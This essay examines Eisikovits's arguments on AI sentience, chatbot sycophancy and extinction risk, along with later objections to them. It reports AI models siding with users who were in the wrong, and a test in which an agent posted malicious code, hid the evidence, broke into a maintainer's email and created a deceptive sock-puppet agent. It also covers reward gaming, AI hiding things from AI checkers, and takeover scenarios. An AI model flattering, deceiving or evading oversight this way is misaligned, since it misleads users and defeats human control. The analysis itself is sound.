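Rights also probably don't depend on being unpredictable. A man who has eaten the same breakfast and voted for the same party for fifty years has as strong a right not to be tortured as anyone else. Self-government is a better candidate for the basis of rights, and people can govern themselves while being perfectly predictable, for example by always keeping their promises. The essay may still be right about politics. Officials who can forecast what citizens will choose might stop seeing a reason to ask them. Being able to forecast a choice is a bad argument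 for not asking, but rights can weaken because people in power accept bad arguments.

### Sentience as a "red herring"

A person can also lose human company by coming to prefer a machine's. Eisikovits addressed this in a March 2023 essay on sentience, the capacity to have feelings and experiences. Freethink ran it as *AI isn’t close to becoming sentient, we just think it is*. In 2022 a Google engineer declared that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious. Later, Sydney, the nickname of the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine Bing, produced text telling the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. Eisikovits's students worried that such machines were becoming sentient.

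Eisikovits told people not to worry about whether chatbots were sentient. He described ChatGPT and its relatives as "sophisticated sentence completion applications" and said Sydney's outbursts reflected the toxic parts of the internet text in its training data. He called the question of sentience a "red herring", because even if chatbots became much more than this, scientists would take a long time to find out whether they were conscious. He was interested in how readily people imagine that they are. People name boats and storms, and older people in Japan have grown attached to care robots that neither look nor talk like humans. People will form much stronger attachments to a machine that talks fluently, and Eisikovits did not trust technology companies not to exploit those attachments.

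The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people owe some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems will have such a chance by 2030. If a system can suffer, its suffering doesn't depend on whether users are fond of it. Eisikovits treats the difficulty of finding out whether AI is sentient as a reason to worry about something else, while Sebo and Long treat it as a reason for caution, since people who wait for certainty may mistreat many conscious beings in the meantime.

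Their objection succeeds if "red herring" is meant as a verdict on everything that matters about chatbots. Describing a system's task as completing sentences doesn't settle what happens inside it, and people who mistakenly attribute feelings to machines could also overlook real ones. But Eisikovits's worry about attachment still holds, because it concerns what happens to the user.

In Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, the spaceship's computer, HAL, refuses to open the doors and let the astronaut Dave back in. Eisikovits retold the story in a live debate with Hughes in May 2026, which Long Now Boston summarized in *AI and existential risk* (2026). In his version, the danger is that Dave comes to prefer HAL, with its endless patience and films tailored to his taste, to the other astronauts. Dave could make that choice whether or not HAL has feelings. Even if HAL does have them,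 and Dave is not mistaken about what it is, he still sees less of his colleagues and gets less practice at living with them.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

People may prefer chatbots because they flatter as well as because they are patient. In February 2026 Eisikovits and Turner, the former fellow who had studied brain-machine interfaces, published a paper on sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to put the user's approval before accuracy or sound advice. They explained it for general readers in *AI chatbots can prioritize flattery over facts*. Chatbots learn from text in which people often flatter one another. Companies then train them further on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and people tend to rate agreeable replies higher. Agreeable chatbots also keep customers, so companies have little reason to correct this. When OpenAI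 replaced a warmer model with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025, so many users complained that it brought the old model back.

The paper uses Aristotle's distinction between the obsequious person, who simply wants to please, and the flatterer, who wants to gain by pleasing. Turner and Eisikovits put chatbots in the first category and the companies that profit from them in the second. They don't mean that a chatbot has a character, since they think no AI is aware of anything yet.

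Some of the harms of sycophancy that Turner and Eisikovits list come from bad information, as when a general hears that an unprepared division is ready to fight. Others are closer to the erosion argument. A person who always hears that their ideas are brilliant becomes worse at spotting their own weaknesses, and someone used to an agreeable chatbot learns the wrong habits for dealing with people, who disagree and get bored. Aristotle thought the best kind of friendship needs trust and equality, and Turner and Eisikovits think a sycophant can offer neither.

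Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common sycophancy is in AI models and how it affects people. The 11 models they tested endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some of the test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, the models sided with that person 51% of the time. In one case described by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top reply on Reddit said that visitors should take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

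The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants, having registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. In two, people imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or did not. Those whose chatbot took their side rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects in the imagined disputes were two to three times as large. Participants still rated the sycophantic replies as better and were more inclined to use the same chatbot again.

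The study had no neutral condition, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people more apologetic rather than flattery making them less so. That would still matter, because a chatbot that never criticises people would not prompt them to apologise.

One result from Cheng and colleagues is awkward for Eisikovits's 2023 essay, which treated anthropomorphism as the main danger. Whether replies had a warm, human-like style or a neutral, machine-like one made no significant difference to how far people thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. It also didn't matter whether people believed a person or an AI had written the reply. The effect of flattery was stronger among people who saw the adviser as objective. At least in a single exchange, flattery does not work by making people forget they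 are talking to a machine, and it may work better when they trust the machine to be impartial. Attachments that grow over months could be different, but Cheng and colleagues did not study those.

In a letter to *Science*, Shaoshuai Meng, a life scientist at Peking University, criticised the choice of human responses to compare with the chatbots'. Meng wrote that highly rated online comments and expert answers may not show how people behave in real social life, because humans are also likely to be sycophantic (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that they had chosen people with no stake in the dispute because many users expect a chatbot to be a neutral outsider. They had obtained similar results with paid online workers. They wrote that it remains an open question whether friends and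 relatives would differ more or less from the chatbots.

Meng's criticism applies to the 49% figure but not to the three experiments, which compared two kinds of reply and needed no human baseline. It still matters a good deal for Eisikovits's argument, because people who turn to a chatbot after a quarrel would usually otherwise turn to a friend, and friends often take sides. If friends flatter as much as chatbots do, switching to a chatbot makes the advice less honest by a smaller margin than the comparison with strangers suggests. But a friend has reasons for honesty that a stranger lacks, such as knowing the other person in the quarrel or expecting to hear about it again.

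Cheng worries that people will lose the skills to handle difficult social situations (Stanford, 2026). This is the erosion argument applied to friendship, but the experiments can't confirm it because they recorded only what people thought and intended after one exchange. A lasting loss of skill would show up in how people handled a quarrel months later, without a chatbot to consult.

Eisikovits and Turner want companies to test their chatbots for sycophancy and publish the results. Such audits could help with bad advice, but they would do less about Dave's attachment to HAL. Even if HAL passed every test and told Dave when he was in the wrong, it would never be tired or busy with troubles of its own, so he might still prefer its company to that of the other astronauts.

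## Extinction risk: why he dismisses it, and the objections

In the film, HAL also kills most of the crew. Eisikovits thinks people worry too much about that part of the story, and in the July 2023 essay he gave three reasons:

1. AI has done nothing comparable to what pandemics and nuclear weapons have done.
2. AI performs specific tasks. It cannot make broad judgments, or plan the goals and subgoals that a catastrophe would require.
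3. AI lacks autonomous access to enough critical infrastructure to do that much damage.

Eisikovits concluded that scenarios in which AI destroys humanity are science fiction. Few people seem to have answered the essay directly, and most objections to it come from work on extinction risk that doesn't mention him.

### The paper clip maximizer and the case in 2023

The Center for AI Safety had put AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Eisikovits objected that AI had done nothing comparable. COVID-19 had killed almost seven million people. The bombs that fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably killed more than 200,000, and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 brought the world close to annihilation.

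The best-known account of how AI could cause human extinction is Bostrom's paper clip maximizer, a very capable AI system given the single task of making as many paper clips as possible. It takes metal wherever it can, for example by wrecking factories and cars, because more metal means more paper clips. It also tries to stop people from switching it off, since that would mean fewer paper clips. It does all this without any hostility toward people. Eisikovits added a smaller version, in which an AI told to book a table at a popular restaurant shuts down phone networks and traffic lights to keep other diners away.

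In *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025), the artist and researcher Dejan Grba makes a similar complaint about Bostrom's work. He sees no reason to believe that software built to pursue a fixed goal would come up with the idea of domination and make it its ultimate purpose. But the paper clip machine would only have to take control of things as a step towards making more paper clips, not as its ultimate purpose. Much therefore depends on whether AI can plan and carry out such steps, which Eisikovits denied in his second reason.

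### What AI can do in late 2026

His position was fairly well supported at the time. According to foxphilip's *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, the best models of 2023 could complete tasks that take a person a few minutes, such as fixing a simple bug. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. To do this, an agent has to divide the work into steps, run experiments and change its approach when one fails.

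In a November lecture, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a more troubling example, from a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, while trying to complete a challenge. The project's maintainer was an obstacle. The agent hid the evidence of its actions and broke into the maintainer's email. It also created a second agent, which posed as a user and argued that the request was reasonable.

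This resembles the restaurant scenario, though with far less at stake. The agent had a goal, a person was in the way, and it found ways around them that nobody had asked for. Eisikovits's claim that AI cannot plan goals and subgoals no longer holds.

Eisikovits's claim about access is only partly out of date. He seems to have meant the access that people give to AI, but an agent that can break into an email account or deceive its owner can get some access for itself. Controlling a country's power stations would be much harder, and nobody has shown that an AI system could do it on its own.

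His second reason has also held up better on broad judgment than on planning. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests in a November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

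Agents are unreliable on ordinary work too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks about running AI models. The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks make AI look far more capable than it is. He gives an extrapolation from benchmark scores in which the best models of September succeed 80% of the time on tasks lasting 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's estimate from its own internal work, which works out to about 12 minutes.

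An agent that fails this often would be poorly suited to overpowering humanity, because the plot would be long and an early failure could alert people to it. Low reliability is much less reassuring when an agent can try again without anyone noticing, because many attempts can make up for a low success rate.

### What a forecast needs

Even if all three of Eisikovits's reasons were still true, they would describe what AI can do now, while the people who signed the 2023 statement were worried about advanced systems that did not exist yet. Nuclear weapons, his own example, had never killed anyone in war as of 5 August 1945. Anyone who argued from that record that they were nowhere near as dangerous as influenza would have been proved wrong the next day, when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

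To argue that a catastrophe is unlikely, Eisikovits would need to show that progress will stall, that developers will be able to control much more capable systems, or that even an uncontrolled system could not do enough harm. His 2023 statement that AI was "far from" being able to plan such things is at least a loose claim about the future, but AI's planning ability covered much of that distance in about three years.

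People who forecast AI progress disagree sharply about what comes next. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August the most bullish of them gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds after METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, although METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. However, Naam found that the length of real-work tasks OpenAI's agents could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than such forecasts imply. METR (2026) also thought that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research, although it was a substantial step up on tasks whose results are easy to check.

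The forecast moved by more than a year in one autumn, so it is not very stable, and Naam may be right. But if so, it will be because progress slows or because real work is harder than benchmarks suggest, and AI's weakness in 2023 is not much evidence of either.

### The debate of May 2026

By the time of his live debate with Hughes, Eisikovits had arguments that depend less on what AI cannot do. This account follows the summary by the host, Long Now Boston. The two men swapped their usual roles, so Hughes, normally the optimist, argued that AI might end the human race. He separated three things that people lump together as "artificial general intelligence": software that can replace human labour, systems that have begun to improve themselves, and machines that are self-aware and have wants of their own, which are still speculative. He argued that a tool as powerful as a nuclear weapon is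 dangerous in anyone's hands, whether or not machines ever become self-aware.

Eisikovits's first reply was that expertise in building AI does not qualify someone to predict its future. Socrates complained about craftsmen who had mastered their trade and assumed they were wise about everything else. Eisikovits similarly argued that Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks is no evidence that Hinton can predict what the machines will do. He also suggested that talk of doom is partly self-aggrandizement and partly good marketing.

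He is right that a prize does not settle the matter, but the same caution applies to engineers and philosophers who say that AI is safe. That caution also doesn't address the experts' reasons. Someone who trains these systems might have no special knowledge of war or politics and still be well placed to explain why training goes wrong.

He also argued that people who fear a catastrophe overrate intelligence as a source of worldly success and forget that a catastrophe would need "boots on the ground". The cleverest person in a country rarely runs it. Getting from a capable model to a catastrophe would also take many steps that could easily fail. Someone has to obtain materials, move them, build things and keep other people from noticing. If a plan has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of working, and needs all of them to work, it succeeds only about 11% of the time.

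This is a better argument than anything in the 2023 essay, and it would still apply to an AI much cleverer than any person. Like that sum, though, it assumes that the steps are independent and that the machine gets one attempt. An AI system could run many copies of itself, try several plans and pay or deceive people into doing the physical work, as the agent on GitHub tried to deceive the maintainer. Some routes also need fewer people. A virus, for example, spreads by itself once someone has released it, without the daily supplies an invading army needs. The argument is a good reason to lower one's estimate of the risk, but not to nearly zero.

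Finally, Eisikovits said, presumably joking, that out of a hundred minutes of worry he would spend 99 on nuclear weapons and the last one eating peanuts. His serious point is that nuclear weapons exist in large numbers and governments have come close to using them. But the nuclear catastrophe people fear hasn't happened either. Their fear is also a forecast, based on what they know about the weapons and the states that own them. If that kind of reasoning is good enough for nuclear war, Eisikovits can't reject it for AI just because the disaster hasn't happened.

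### The warnings at the Hinton Lectures

Christiano spoke on three consecutive evenings in Toronto in November 2026, at a lecture series that Hinton hosts. He helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback and had recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called his most important sentence, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". In *Driverless* (Wells 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He put the chance of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

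On a podcast the following week, he gave a lower figure for a shorter period, describing the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" and stressing that he was speaking as a private citizen (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). These figures are his personal judgments, not calculations, and his reasons for them matter more.

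One reason is how companies train AI. They reward a model for answers that score well, and a model can score well without pursuing the goals its developers intended. Models also get better at gaming the score as they become more capable, and Christiano gave the agent on GitHub as an example. Hinton made the point more generally, telling the audience that being intelligent and wanting what people want are "two very different things". He compared human supervision of a much more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and added that nature offers few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent.

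Christiano's other main reason is speed. In *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argues that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October than the previous decade had, and asks what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power for experiments, but companies are also trying much harder to automate it. He expects people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow and will have to rely on AI to check other AI, which may be able to hide what it is doing.

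Eisikovits's remark about craftsmen does not rebut these reasons, because they don't depend on anyone's reputation. The charge of marketing also fits Christiano poorly. He wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, a position unlikely to promote OpenAI. He had also long believed that AI would develop fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

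Even so, these reasons better explain why AI might pursue goals nobody wanted than how it would defeat an army. Someone who doubts the scenario because so many of its steps could fail can accept everything Christiano and Hinton say about training and still think 50% is much too high an estimate of the risk, but they would find it harder to dismiss the fear as science fiction.

A takeover could also happen without extinction. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die, but he would count it as a takeover even if everyone lived, because it would end human self-determination. That outcome is close to what Eisikovits fears, though it would happen far more suddenly.

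### Whether talk of doom distracts people

Eisikovits also complained in 2023 that visions of cataclysm obscure subtler costs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested a version of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

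This is good evidence against the simplest form of the complaint, that worrying about one risk makes people worry less about another, but weaker evidence about Eisikovits's own concern. Reading a few headlines is different from hearing about doom for three years, and most people have already heard that AI can be biased. They may more easily forget a harm that hardly anyone has described to them, such as a loan officer's loss of practice.

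Other critics focus more on how such talk affects policy. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) review 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and find many bold claims with little support, and not much about infrastructure, corporate power or politics. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's phrase about extinction in a 2023 speech to the European Parliament. They also cite critics who say that bills such as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, steer debate towards speculative threats and away from present ones.

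In *主張：「超知能」近づく？*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the linguist Emily Bender argue that the phrase "rogue model" lets companies shift responsibility onto their products. The warning is fair in the GitHub case, since people built that agent and decided what it could access.

The experiments do not refute these critics, because talk of extinction could still take up legislators' limited time even if it does not displace survey respondents' other worries. But SB 1047 is an awkward example for the critics, since its safety tests and legal liability would have given large companies a reason to prevent present harms as well. Even if the critics are right, this would do little to support Eisikovits's argument. The neglected harms that concern Bareis and colleagues include monopoly and the policing of vulnerable groups. If politicians stopped talking about extinction, they would probably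 turn to those harms before the decline of practical judgment.

### Erosion as a route to catastrophe

The complaint about distraction treats erosion and extinction as rivals for attention. Some researchers think that slow losses could themselves end in catastrophe.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as taxpayers, soldiers, workers and customers. As AI does more of the work, those in charge would have less reason to care what people want. Citizens could still vote, but a government that draws its revenue from automated companies could ignore them, and the companies could use their wealth to shape the law. Each change would make the next one easier. This could happen without any machine rebelling, and there may be no single day on which people lose control. Kulveit and colleagues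 think humans could permanently lose the ability to influence their own future, and perhaps even the resources they need to live.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a related distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). A decisive risk is a sudden event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, insecure computer systems and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it can't recover from a shock. For example, a country with trusted news and a working government would probably get through a cyberattack that cut off its electricity for two weeks, but a country where nobody believes official announcements and the engineers have forgotten how to run the grid by hand might not.

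Eisikovits does not go this far, since he wrote that the species would survive the losses he describes. But his argument is connected to Kulveit and colleagues' because people who have stopped making decisions will find it harder to notice that the software is deciding badly, or to take over from it. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, though, people lose influence because nobody needs them any more, which could happen even to people with excellent judgment. Like the forecasts of a takeover, both accounts describe what might happen, and no experiment has tested either from beginning to end.

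The objections expose a tension in Eisikovits's position. His erosion argument is strongest if AI judges well, because people will hand more decisions to software that makes good ones, but his 2023 dismissal of extinction risk is strongest if AI judges badly. Both arguments could hold while software could decide on loans but could not plan anything as complicated as shutting down a city's traffic. The gap between those abilities has since narrowed, and each improvement in AI's judgment strengthens the erosion argument while weakening his case for dismissing extinction risk.

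He could give up the claim that AI lacks judgment and rely on the argument about fragile steps, as he largely did in May 2026. But the erosion argument weakens that argument too. The steps are fragile because at each one a person might refuse a payment, question an order or notice that something is wrong. If people hand those decisions to software as well, fewer people will be in a position to stop a dangerous plan.
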